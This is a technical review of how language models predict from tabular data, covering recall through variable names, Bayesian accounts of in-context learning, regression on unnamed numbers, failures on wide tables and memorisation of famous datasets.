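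The reasoning traces show that the models have relevant knowledge and that names elicit it, but not that this knowledge produced the predictions. A model given a prompt about soil will write about soil whether or not that text affects its answer, and the names could improve the predictions in some other way. With names in the prompt, reasoning raised R² in only 49 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. The predictions with and without reasoning had a median correlation of 0.93, so the models mostly reached similar numbers without writing out their reasoning.

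### Tasks that only the names can settle

In a real dataset, the variable names and the numbers agree, so it's hard to tell which a model followed. To separate the two, Ma and colleagues built 25 tasks from textbook formulas, each with two inputs that play different roles. One task uses the formula for how far a beam sags, C/(width × depth³), where C depends on load, length and material.

In every example, the width equals the depth. For the timber beam from earlier, the examples might include a 100 × 100 mm beam that sags by 2.0 mm and a 200 × 200 mm beam that sags by 0.125 mm. These fit the true formula and fit equally well if width and depth are swapped in it. The model must then predict the deflection of a beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep. The true formula gives 0.25 mm and the swapped one gives 1.0 mm, and it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which is right.

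To measure which version a model followed, Ma and colleagues compared its predictions for the inputs (u, v) and (v, u) in a relation score:

T = log[ŷ(u, v)/ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v)/f(v, u)]

Here ŷ is the model's prediction and f is the true formula. A model that predicts 0.25 mm for the 100 × 200 beam and 1.0 mm for the 200 × 100 beam scores log 0.25/log 0.25, or 1. If it swaps the two predictions, it scores −1, and if it predicts 0.5 mm for both, it scores 0.

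The median score on the beam task was 0.95 with correct names, −0.82 with the names swapped and everything else unchanged, and 0 with neutral descriptions ("first geometric dimension"). The score had the expected sign in all 25 tasks. In 92.1% of 2,500 paired comparisons, swapping the names moved the predictions in the direction the names implied. A typical prediction missed the value implied by the names by 0.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and by 56.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

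These results are the clearest evidence for recall through names, because the numbers were the same in every condition. But the cases favoured recall, since the formulas are in standard textbooks and each prompt also described the physical setting, such as a slender beam with a load in the middle. A model may recall much less about a relationship that is not in textbooks.

### Examples that contradict the names

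Suppose now that the measurements disagree with the headings, perhaps because someone has mislabelled two columns. Bayes' rule specifies how much evidence should change a belief. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and data D, it can take this form:

P(H₁ | D)/P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁)/P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁)/P(D | H₂)]

The left side is the posterior odds, which express how strongly one should favour H₁ over H₂ after seeing the data. The prior odds, P(H₁)/P(H₂), express how strongly one favoured H₁ before seeing the data. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is large if the data are much more probable under H₁ than under H₂. In this experiment, H₁ is the relationship that the names imply, and H₂ is the same relationship with the two inputs exchanged. Ma and colleagues propose that the prior odds come from the names and the likelihood ratio comes from the examples.

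To test this, they took 12 of the tasks and replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradict the names. In these, the two inputs differ and the target follows the exchanged formula. They defined the prior weight as the share of the prediction that comes from the names rather than the examples:

prior weight = (T_named − T_unnamed)/(1 − T_unnamed)

Both scores come from prompts with the same number of contradicting examples. The denominator is 1, the score for complete agreement with the names, minus the score that the examples produce on their own. The numerator is the amount by which the names raise that score. The weight is 0 if the names have no effect and 1 if the model ignores the examples. The table shows the calculation for the beam and compares it with a task on the shear strength of soil.

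| Contradicting examples out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam: score with names | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.18 | −0.70 |
| Beam: score without names | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.93 |
| Beam: prior weight | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Soil: score with names | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soil: score without names | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.97 |

With two contradicting examples, the beam's prior weight is (0.18 + 0.36)/(1 + 0.36), or 0.40. On the soil task, the typical prediction did not change even when every example contradicted the names. Over all 12 tasks, the median score fell from 0.89 with no contradicting examples to −0.24 with five. When the prompt had no names, the score fell to −0.24 with only about 2.4 contradicting examples.

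The prior weight, averaged over one to five contradicting examples, was 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-5.2, 0.29 for Qwen3.5 and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A high weight helps when the examples don't determine the answer, but a researcher whose new material behaves unusually might want a model whose predictions follow the examples sooner.

Ma and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 20 examples per prompt and fitted what they call a Bayesian observer to the results. The observer starts with log odds a in favour of the relationship the names suggest and subtracts b for each contradicting example, so the probability of that relationship after k such examples is 1/(1 + e^−(a − kb)). The names can change a but not b. For Gemini 3 Flash, the median fitted prior was 0.92, or odds of 11.5 to 1, and each contradicting example typically multiplied the odds of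 the exchanged relationship by 1.52. If we combine these two medians, five contradicting examples would cut the odds to 11.5/1.52⁵, or about 1.4 to 1, and a sixth would make the exchanged relationship slightly more likely.

They fitted the observer to prompts with up to five contradicting examples, then used it to predict the prior weights for prompts with 8, 12, 16 and 20. For four of the models, the predicted weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.87 to 0.997. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, with a correlation of −0.80. It barely relied on the names to begin with, and its predictions moved towards the contradicting examples faster with names in the prompt than without them, which an observer can't reproduce if names affect only its starting point.

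### Asking the model only for a prior

*AutoElicit* (2024) uses the language model only to supply prior distributions for the coefficients of a linear model, then updates them on the data with standard Bayesian statistics. For a single coefficient, the result is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate from the data, each weighted by one over its squared standard deviation. A wrong prior mean therefore distorts the result more when the language model understates its uncertainty. For example, if the prior's mean is −0.6, the estimate from the data is −0.2 and both have a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined estimate is −0.4. If the language model gives the prior a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, the combined estimate is −0.52.

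Elicited priors are usually compared with a prior that contains no information, which is easy to beat on small samples. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) instead compares them with the best conventional methods for shrinking coefficients towards zero. One of its datasets consists of New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the models were trained. With 20 sales to learn from, the language model's prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8%, but by 100 sales the advantage had disappeared. Among 18 further problems selected by a fixed rule, the prior clearly helped on six (by 1.7% to 7.4%) and clearly hurt on four (by 8.8% to 57%). Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions don't match how the data were generated.

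These gains are much smaller than those of Ma and colleagues, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Zou and Liu's smallest sample had 20 rows rather than five, and a linear model can use only one number and its uncertainty per feature. They also took most of their priors from a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The two studies do agree about the role of variable names and the kind of knowledge they recall. When Zou and Liu removed the names, Claude Opus 4.7 returned a centre of zero and a standard deviation of one for every coefficient, which amounts to no guess. In three physics and economics problems that Zou and Liu constructed, the model gave the right sign to every variable that mattered and exactly zero to every one that didn't, but it got the sizes wrong. Similarly, Riegler and Hellton (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in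 Bayesian Statistics*, found that language models could identify the direction of associations but that their moderately informative priors were often too confident. Knowing directions without magnitudes would also explain why Ma and colleagues' models predicted so poorly with no examples and so much better with five.

In Zou and Liu's experiments, the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, and models from different developers made nearly the same mistakes. Much of the error arose because the models tended to report how each feature relates to the target on its own, whereas a regression coefficient measures a feature's effect with the others held constant. Large houses have more bathrooms, for example, so bathrooms go with high prices even if an extra bathroom in a house of a given size adds little to the price. The models' 95% intervals were also unreliable, containing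 anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the case.

An even more modest use is to have the language model choose the features and train a conventional learner on them. Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) reported in *LLM-Select* that language models given only names and a task description could choose features about as well as the LASSO, a standard method that uses the data. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) obtained less favourable results on six datasets in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*. In classification, XGBoost had a mean AUROC of 0.819 with features chosen by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, compared with 0.889 to 0.910 with those chosen by four conventional selectors. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.878 but kept twice as many features.

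Real names still helped the small model. With the number of features held equal, they beat anonymised names by 0.196 in R² on the three regression datasets, but by only 0.016 in AUROC on the three classification datasets. But Memar and colleagues trained XGBoost on 60% of each dataset, and in their main comparison they gave the conventional selectors all the labels. With so many labels, a selector needs little prior knowledge. The results don't settle whether names would help someone choose features before collecting any data, which is one of the uses Jeong and colleagues had in mind.

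### When examples get in the way of recall

In the studies described so far, examples and variable names worked together unless researchers deliberately made them conflict. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, found that examples can make a model perform worse even when they agree with what it knows. They wrote 60 tasks based on textbook laws from five fields. In one, the model sees temperature readings from a cooling object and must infer the cooling rate, then calculate when the object will reach a given temperature. GPT-5.2 attempted each task using written reasoning, with either no examples or ten from the same law.

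| Field | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% |

A second model, GPT-4o, then classified the written reasoning. In all five fields, GPT-5.2 derived its answer from the law alone 6 to 20 percentage points less often when it had examples, and more often fitted a pattern to the examples or mixed the two approaches. Jang and colleagues conclude that examples displace recall. This lowers accuracy in economics, where recall works well. In geoscience, the model often recalls the right law but applies it with the wrong convention, so the examples help.

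Bayesian updating, in which the prior counts for less as examples accumulate, can't fully explain this displacement, though Ma and colleagues regard the displacement as consistent with it. Jang and colleagues' examples come from the same law that the model recalls, so Bayes' rule would make the model more confident in that law. The drop in accuracy was also too sudden for a prior that fades gradually. In economics, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 76.4% with a single example and only a few points further with ten.

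Displacement doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy either. In 482 of the 600 economics trials with examples, GPT-5.2 still derived the answer from the law alone, according to GPT-4o. Accuracy in those trials was 78.2%, ten points lower than without examples. Most of the overall drop of nearly 16 points therefore seems to have happened in trials where the model still recalled the law. Perhaps the examples make the model apply the law less carefully, or perhaps its written reasoning doesn't fully reflect how it reached the answer.

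In another experiment, Jang and colleagues replaced the scientific vocabulary with made-up terms and left the mathematics unchanged. Accuracy fell to between 2.5% and 14% without examples, and was between 22% and 40% with ten. The model apparently recognises a law by its vocabulary rather than working it out from the structure of the problem.

The two sets of results are compatible in practice. In a textbook problem, a model can recall the complete answer, so examples add little. On the messy datasets of Ma and colleagues, recall alone did badly, and median accuracy improved with every increase in the number of examples.

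### Does the model carry out Bayesian updating?

Ma and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural and leave open what happens inside the models. Even as a description of behaviour, the Bayesian account is less secure than the correlations suggest. Each correlation rests on four points along a falling curve, and almost any other falling curve would correlate well with it. On individual tasks, the observer's typical error in predicting the relation score with names was between 0.26 and 0.58, on a scale from −1 to 1. The formal test of fit didn't reject the observer for any model, even DeepSeek-V3.2, which clearly departs from it, so passing the test is weak evidence that the observer fits.

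A more basic problem is that the strength of the evidence is a free parameter of the observer, fitted to each model. The formulas in these tasks are exact. For example, a beam 120 mm wide and 180 mm deep should sag by 0.29 mm if the names are right and by 0.64 mm if the roles of width and depth are swapped. If the prompt gives 0.64 mm, someone who trusts the measurement should conclude from this one example that the names are wrong. Yet in the fitted observers, a contradicting example multiplies the odds that the names are wrong by only 1.07 to 1.58, depending on the model. That would be reasonable only for someone who thought the measurements were extremely noisy. The models change their predictions in the right direction and at a regular pace, but far more slowly than the evidence warrants.

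Other mechanisms could produce the same kind of curve. A network might compute one answer from recall and another from the most similar examples, then blend them with a weight that depends on how many examples contradict the recalled knowledge. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found that models' updates on dice rolls and similar data resemble Bayesian updates, but that a Bayesian model fits them better if it gradually discounts older evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also treats learning from examples as a change in belief, but each example adds less than the one before. Both differ from Ma and colleagues' observer, which gives every contradicting example the same weight.

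There are more direct tests, which look for properties that any Bayesian learner must have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used one called the martingale property. It applies to data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of a coin. In symbols, with n observations z₁, …, zₙ, it requires that for every k

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

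Suppose a model has seen ten coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.6. If it generates 50 more tosses and then predicts again, its average prediction over many such runs should still be 0.6, because it has learned nothing new. Falck and colleagues tested this on simple synthetic data with models that are now old, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. The property held over short stretches, but the predictions drifted over longer ones, and they concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Larger models came closer, but their updates matched the correct posterior only occasionally.

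In theory, though, an ideal predictor trained on a suitable mixture of sources would learn from its prompt by implicit Bayesian inference. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof of this depends on specific assumptions about the training data and doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. Even if a model's predictions agree with Bayes' rule, that doesn't show where its knowledge came from.

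Whether a language model behaves like a Bayesian learner matters to anyone who needs a measure of uncertainty along with a prediction. A Bayesian learner would give the same answer whatever the order of the rows, and its uncertainty would be meaningful. Some methods also assume that the model is Bayesian. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) inferred GPT-4's priors by chaining its answers, using each one as the data for the next. In theory, such a chain settles on the learner's prior if the learner draws its answers from a Bayesian posterior.

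Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs without reasoning. Ma and colleagues also obtained their main predictions without having the model reason. Models that could reason did far better, and with code execution they closely approximated even posteriors with no exact formula. A user who needs a proper posterior can therefore ask the model to write a program that calculates it.

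## Learning from unnamed numbers in the prompt

The five models that Ma and colleagues tested still learned from extra rows without variable names in the prompt, and 11 of the 20 datasets also had no text entries that could help. It isn't obvious how a language model learned to do this, because predicting the next word of a web page doesn't look like practice for regression.

### Continuing a pattern without words

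*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) offers a simple explanation. A prompt with examples is a series of items that follow one pattern, with the last item unfinished. Published text contains many such series, from price lists to verb tables. A network could learn each kind separately, but with enough parameters and data, it may predict text better by learning to continue series in general. It could then continue a series whose contents never appeared in training.

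The most basic way for a model to learn from unnamed numbers in the prompt is to copy them. Suppose a prompt contains the code K7 followed by 31, and K7 appears again later. Attention, the part of a transformer that relates one position to another, can find the earlier K7, retrieve what came after it and raise the probability of 31. Researchers have found attention heads that do this in many transformers, and call them induction heads. These heads don't need any information about what K7 is.

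Exact copying doesn't help with a beam whose dimensions match none of the examples. A looser version would give each example a weight according to its similarity to the new row, and average the answers:

ŷ = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where the weights wᵢ are positive and sum to 1

For the beam that is 100 mm wide and 50 mm deep, the weights might be 0.6 for the 100 × 100 beam, 0.3 for the 50 × 100 beam and 0.1 for the 50 × 200 beam. The prediction would be 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 2.5 mm. The true value is 16 mm, and no choice of weights would get close, because an average can't exceed the largest value in the examples, which is 4.0 mm. A model that correctly predicts values outside the range of its examples must therefore be doing something other than averaging them.

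### Neighbours, regression or Bayes?

Theories of in-context learning differ on what the network computes from the examples. The main candidates give very different answers for the three completed beams.

| Method | Predicted deflection (mm) |
|---|---|
| Copy the nearest example | 2.0 |
| Fit a linear function of width and depth | 3.75 |
| Fit a linear function to the logarithms | 16 |
| Average the two fitted functions equally | 9.9 |

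Copying the nearest example is the extreme case of weighting examples by similarity. According to the regression account, the network's layers instead do the equivalent of fitting a function to the examples, perhaps by least squares or by small corrective steps like those of training. The prediction then depends on the kind of function fitted. Here, a linear fit to the logarithms recovers the true formula because deflection is a product of powers of width and depth.

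On the Bayesian account, the network averages over many possible functions, weighting each by its probability given the examples. Both fitted functions in the table match all three rows exactly, so the rows are no evidence for one over the other. A learner that started out considering the two equally probable would predict 9.9 mm.

In practice these accounts overlap. Ridge regression gives the same predictions as Bayesian inference about a linear function, if the prior on the weights and the noise are both normally distributed. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian prior over functions, in which a formula called the kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs should agree. A common choice is

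k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length scale. If ℓ is short, only nearby examples affect a prediction, and the Gaussian process behaves much like a nearest-neighbour method. A good match with one of these methods is therefore weak evidence against the others.

The answer may also depend on whether the knowledge comes from the prompt or from the model's weights. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which transformers generalised mostly by similarity from examples in the prompt, but mostly by rules from knowledge stored in their weights. If large models do the same, they would probably predict about 2 mm for an unnamed beam and about 16 mm for a named one.

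Much of the theory comes from small transformers trained without any text. In 2022, Garg and colleagues trained such networks on sequences of the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. Each sequence used a new random function f, so a network could predict well only by inferring f from the earlier pairs. On linear functions, the trained networks did about as well as least squares, the best possible method for that task. TabPFN applies the same idea at a much larger scale.

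These experiments show that a transformer can learn a regression algorithm if its training rewards one, but they leave open whether web text does. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction and tests language models not trained for regression.

Testing the Bayesian account requires functions from a known source. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses functions drawn from Gaussian processes with known kernels, so one can calculate the best possible prediction for any number of examples and compare its error with a language model's. One can also estimate which kernel best explains the model's predictions, and therefore what kind of function the model is biased toward, before and after further training.

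### Early evidence from patterns, functions and bytes

Mirchandani and colleagues tested whether language models could continue patterns with no verbal content. Many of the patterns came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one small coloured grid into another. They wrote each grid as a string of digits and gave the model about three solved examples per puzzle. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a successor to GPT-3, solved 85 of 800 puzzles, compared with 130 for an earlier brute-force search using hand-written grid operations.

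They then replaced each digit with a token drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so every 8 might become "falls". The model still solved 44 puzzles on average. On a second set of generated puzzles, with operations such as reversing or swapping parts of a sequence, accuracy fell from 75% to 58%. Much of the ability therefore doesn't depend on what the symbols are. The rest may have come from familiarity with digits, or from ARC puzzles in the training data.

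How the tokeniser split the grids mattered too. Without spaces between the digits, it could merge an 8 and a 6 into one token and hide the pattern. Mirchandani and colleagues think this is why earlier tests found scores near zero. Newer models that reason in writing have solved most of the original ARC puzzles, so ARC is no longer a hard test. But because these models reason in writing, their scores are a poor guide to what the network can do with a pattern directly.

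In the result most relevant to prediction, several models continued a sine wave almost perfectly when given three to five periods of it as integers from 0 to 100. They could also continue a wave whose swings grew over time, which requires values larger than any in the prompt. A weighted average of the examples can't produce those values, so similarity alone doesn't explain what these models did.

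Vacareanu and colleagues tested 12 language models on regression. They gave each model 50 examples with labels such as "Feature 1" and "Output", and compared its predictions with those of conventional methods at their default settings. In one task, the output was a multiple of one of the three inputs and did not depend on the other two. The table shows the mean absolute error over 100 repetitions.

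| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Claude 3 Opus's predictions were about as accurate as the data allowed. The inputs were rounded to two decimals, which moves each by 0.0025 on average, and the average slope was 50, so even someone who knew the exact line would miss by about 0.125. Beating the random forest is less impressive, because tree ensembles approximate a straight line with steps. Linear regression is a stronger baseline, but it assumes a linear relationship, which Claude 3 Opus had to infer from the examples.

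The language models also did well on curved functions. On Friedman #2, a standard test function of four variables, Claude 3 beat every conventional method except regression with polynomial terms. Its formula appears in popular software, so Vacareanu and colleagues also wrote new functions, including a rising line with waves in it:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100)

Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models. However, language models performed poorly when a randomly initialised neural network generated the outputs. Perhaps training on text and code favours functions that have a short formula. This bias would be useful in physics but less useful where no short formula exists.

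Vacareanu and colleagues measured how quickly the models learned by adding up their errors as the number of examples grew. This total rises in a straight line if a model never improves. A flattening curve fitted better for Claude 3 and GPT-4 on six of seven functions, while a straight line fitted better for the much smaller Mistral 7B on six of seven. The ability to keep improving with more examples therefore seems to have come with stronger models, although choosing among three fitted curves is a rough way to measure it.

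Results on real data are more mixed. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a separate chemistry model to turn each molecule into a vector, which they compressed to 20 numbers. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B labelled examples with either these numbers or the molecule's usual text notation. On ESOL, a dataset of solubility in water, the numbers worked slightly better, with a root mean squared error (lower is better) of 1.11 against 1.16. On AqSolDB, another solubility dataset, they did much worse, at 2.91 against 1.92. The text notation did better on four of the five datasets, perhaps because it lets the model use chemistry it learned in training.

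Zhang and colleagues also inserted the vectors directly into the network's input layer instead of writing them as text. On ESOL, the two simplest methods of insertion gave errors of 1.69 and 1.73, worse than the 1.41 from random noise in place of the vectors. Adjusting the vectors to resemble the network's normal inputs reduced the error to 1.19, so the form of the numbers evidently affects whether a text-trained network can use them.

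Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) took the idea furthest from language in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Any model that predicts the next symbol can be used to compress data, because a symbol with predicted probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits. A byte takes 8 bits if the model considers all 256 values equally likely, but 1 bit if the model gave that byte a probability of one half. The compressed size therefore measures how well the model predicts the data.

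| Data | Chinchilla 70B | Standard format |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 43.4% of raw size | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Recorded speech | 16.4% of raw size | 30.3% (FLAC) |

Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained primarily on text, compressed each 8-bit byte to an average of about 3.5 bits for images and 1.3 bits for speech, so it must have picked up regularities in the bytes from the context. Its 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which makes it impractical as a compressor but doesn't affect the question of transfer. The similarity between neighbouring pixels, and between neighbouring sound samples, does matter for that question, because a model can exploit it by expecting the next value to resemble recent ones. This is much simpler than working out how several columns jointly determine a target.

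### Five suspects for the failure on tables

Most of the functions in these experiments had only a few inputs. Garnelo and Czarnecki studied tables with more columns in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. Both have worked on Nexus, a rival model built for tables, so they have an interest in the result, but their experiments are transparent enough to judge independently.

Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complete training set and all the test rows as CSV files (plain text with commas between the values), with columns labelled only by number. The model had to return a class for every test row in one response, without tools or code. They began with 19 datasets and dropped four that the model appeared to have memorised and four on which no conventional method beat guessing. On their scale, always choosing the most common class scores 0 and matching the best conventional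 method scores 1. Claude averaged 0.42 on the remaining 11 datasets.

They then tested five possible reasons.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other until they separate | Improved less than any other method |
| CSV text hides the columns | Add the correct answer as an extra column | Near-perfect at most widths, up to 60 columns |
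| Numbers have too many digits | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimals | No change |
| Too many rows to classify at once | Send the test rows in halves or quarters | 0.42 for all rows, 0.41 for halves and quarters |
| Too many columns | Mix the columns at random into fewer or more columns | Score fell as columns were added |

There is strong evidence that overlap between the classes does not explain Claude's low accuracy. When the classes no longer overlapped at all, the conventional methods succeeded, but Claude got only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy.

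Garnelo and Czarnecki also reject the next three explanations, but the tests don't fully rule them out. Finding an answer in one of 60 columns requires only copying, which transformers do well, so it doesn't show that CSV is harmless when a model has to combine columns. Only a comparison of layouts could show that, and in the TabICLv2 comparison, the choice between two layouts made little difference. Rounding shortens numbers but leaves them as strings of digits, so the weak sense of magnitude that Lyu and colleagues measured could still be part of the problem. Even a quarter of the smallest test set contained seven or eight rows, so none of these requests contained only one row.

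### The random-projection experiment

To test the effect of the number of columns, Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projection, because deleting columns would also delete information. Each new column is a sum of all the old ones, with each old column multiplied by a random number. With the numbers 0.7 and 0.2, for example, a beam 100 mm wide and 50 mm deep gets the value 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 50, or 80. Repeating this with new random numbers produces any number of columns. If there are enough of them, the distances between rows stay roughly the same, so the change should hardly affect a method that relies on distances.

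They projected each dataset to 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, up to its original width. All eight conventional methods stayed level or improved as columns were added, since more projections preserve more of the original information. Only Claude got worse. From about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common class.

The trend was noisy, with a correlation of −0.21 between the number of columns and the score, but a second version of the experiment is more convincing. Garnelo and Czarnecki took artificial datasets with two columns and projected them into 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 columns. The points still lie on a flat plane, so the extra columns add no information. The conventional methods again held steady or improved, while Claude's performance fell rapidly.

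The difficulty probably comes from how the signal is spread across the columns rather than from the number of columns, because Claude easily found the answer among 60. A random projection puts a little of the signal in every column, so the model has to combine many of them. A real table of 30 columns might be considerably easier if two of them held most of the signal.

### What the predictions look like

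Garnelo and Czarnecki mapped Claude's predictions on 20 artificial two-column tasks, including spirals, rings and checkerboards. For each task, they gave Claude 60 labelled points and had it classify 400 more on a regular grid. They repeated this ten times in different orders and took the majority answer to reduce the effect of chance. They then compared Claude's maps with those of 252 versions of conventional classifiers.

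A Gaussian process with a fairly short length scale matched Claude most closely, agreeing on 91.6% of the grid points. A rule that copies the class of the nearest example agreed on 91.0%. Methods based on distance were also the best matches for a second model, Qwen3-235B. These results fit the observation that transformers generalise from a prompt by similarity. They don't settle the theoretical dispute, because the Gaussian process, which is Bayesian, and the pure nearest-neighbour rule match Claude about equally well. The high agreement is also partly expected, since any two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree.

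On the 11 wider datasets, nothing matched well. The best of the 252 classifiers agreed with Claude on 64.8% of predictions, and the top 30 all fell between 64.0% and 64.8%. Garnelo and Czarnecki considered whether Claude might be using an ordinary method and guessing more often as columns are added. They modelled this by replacing some of each classifier's predictions with the most common class, with probability

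z = σ(ad + b)

where d is the number of columns, σ is the logistic function (which turns any number into a probability), and a and b are fitted separately for each classifier. Among the 30 best matches, this raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points.

Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that no standard method, even with noise added, reproduces what Claude does on wide tables. That is fair, but 64.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how often Claude would agree with itself if asked twice. Claude ran at the default temperature, so its answers were partly random, and no fixed classifier can predict the random part. The noise model also covers only one kind of guessing, and Garnelo and Czarnecki acknowledge that Claude may be guessing in a more structured way.

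Claude's explanations were a poor guide to how it had classified the points. In a separate run on the two-column tasks, it had to state the rule behind its predictions. Both the predictions and the stated rule matched the true pattern in six of the 20 tasks. In four, the predictions were right but the rule was wrong, and in the other ten neither matched. So even with two columns, the model often failed on the more complex shapes.

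### Why two studies from 2026 seem to disagree

Garnelo and Czarnecki report that a leading language model does much worse than simple classifiers on tables, while Ma and colleagues report that the two best language models match TabPFN with 100 rows. The models are closely related (Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5), so the difference must come mainly from what the researchers asked them to do.

| | Garnelo and Czarnecki | Ma and colleagues |
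|---|---|---|
| Column names | None | Real names, or none |
| Columns | 4 to 60, median 22 | 4 to 30, median 8 |
| Task | Choose a class | Predict a number |
| Labelled rows | About 120 to 550 | Up to 100 |
| Test rows per request | About 7 to 138 | 1 |

Names are an obvious possible explanation for the language models' performance, and Ma and colleagues' anonymised prompts make it possible to check. Without names, the typical language model scored below TabPFN from 25 rows onwards, but the two best models were still ahead at 50 rows, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.847 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.827, against 0.825 for TabPFN. By 100 rows, both were behind, at 0.881 and 0.879 against 0.908.

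In both studies, a language model given unnamed numbers does worse than a good table model once there are enough rows. Missing names can account for a loss of 0.03 in R², but they can't by themselves account for the much larger drop to guessing.

The number of columns could explain more of the difference, since a typical table in Garnelo and Czarnecki's collection has nearly three times as many as one in Ma and colleagues'. But three of Ma and colleagues' datasets have 30 columns, and the language models' accuracy didn't collapse on them. Given column names and 100 rows, the models were within 0.013 in R² of the conventional methods on two drug solubility datasets and 0.065 behind on the formation enthalpy of hydrocarbons. The names, mostly technical molecular descriptors, had helped little even with five rows.

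This is a weak counterexample to the claim about columns, because in both drug datasets the same compounds appear among the examples and the test rows. A model could do well by finding the matching compound and adjusting its value slightly. The enthalpy dataset has no such known shortcut, and the language models fell further behind on it than on any of the other 19 datasets. Their predictions there were still much better than guesses, so having 30 columns doesn't by itself make prediction impossible.

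The type of task probably also matters. A close numerical prediction earns partial credit under R², whereas a predicted class is either right or wrong. In engineering data, one or two quantities, such as the size of a beam, often explain much of the target, so a model that picks up only those will have a fairly high R². Random projection removes this kind of easy signal.

The remaining possible explanation is the number of test rows per request, which differs more between the studies than anything else. Claude's score didn't improve when Garnelo and Czarnecki cut the test rows to a quarter, which counts against this explanation. But classifying 30 rows at once may be more like classifying 100 than like classifying one. Claude most likely failed because it had to combine many unnamed columns, and answering in batches may have made the problem worse. Running Garnelo and Czarnecki's datasets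 one row at a time would show how much batching affects the score.

In all of these results, the model has to produce its predictions directly. If it could run code, the same model could load the file and fit a random forest or TabPFN, and the number of columns would matter much less. For large tables, running code is almost the only option. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that 100,000 rows of 20 numbers would take up 16 million tokens, which would exceed the model's context window and cost about $80 per attempt.

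## When the model has already seen the dataset

Before running these experiments, Garnelo and Czarnecki discarded four datasets because Claude seemed to have memorized the answers already. Any test on a famous public dataset carries this risk. The 1936 iris dataset lists four measurements and the species for each of 150 flowers, and fits in a CSV file of a few kilobytes. Textbooks, tutorials and code repositories have copied it for decades, usually with the species at the end of each row. A model trained on such a file learns to predict the labels as it would any other text. Models are also most likely to reproduce text word for word when it occurs many times in the training data.

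### Recalling a row and knowing a subject

If the table of beams had been famous, a model could have answered 16 mm because the line "100,50,16" occurred many times in its training text. Remembering that line wouldn't help it with a beam 90 mm wide that isn't in the table, whereas a model that had learned how width and depth affect deflection could predict the deflection of both beams. A model can help a laboratory with new measurements only by knowing how beams behave, because nobody has published those measurements.

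Recall can easily be mistaken for few-shot learning. The examples in a prompt help a model identify a dataset it has already seen, so its accuracy may rise with each example, as it would if the model were learning the pattern. Language models also seem to do best when examples are few, which is when memory gives them the largest advantage over conventional methods that have only those examples to learn from.

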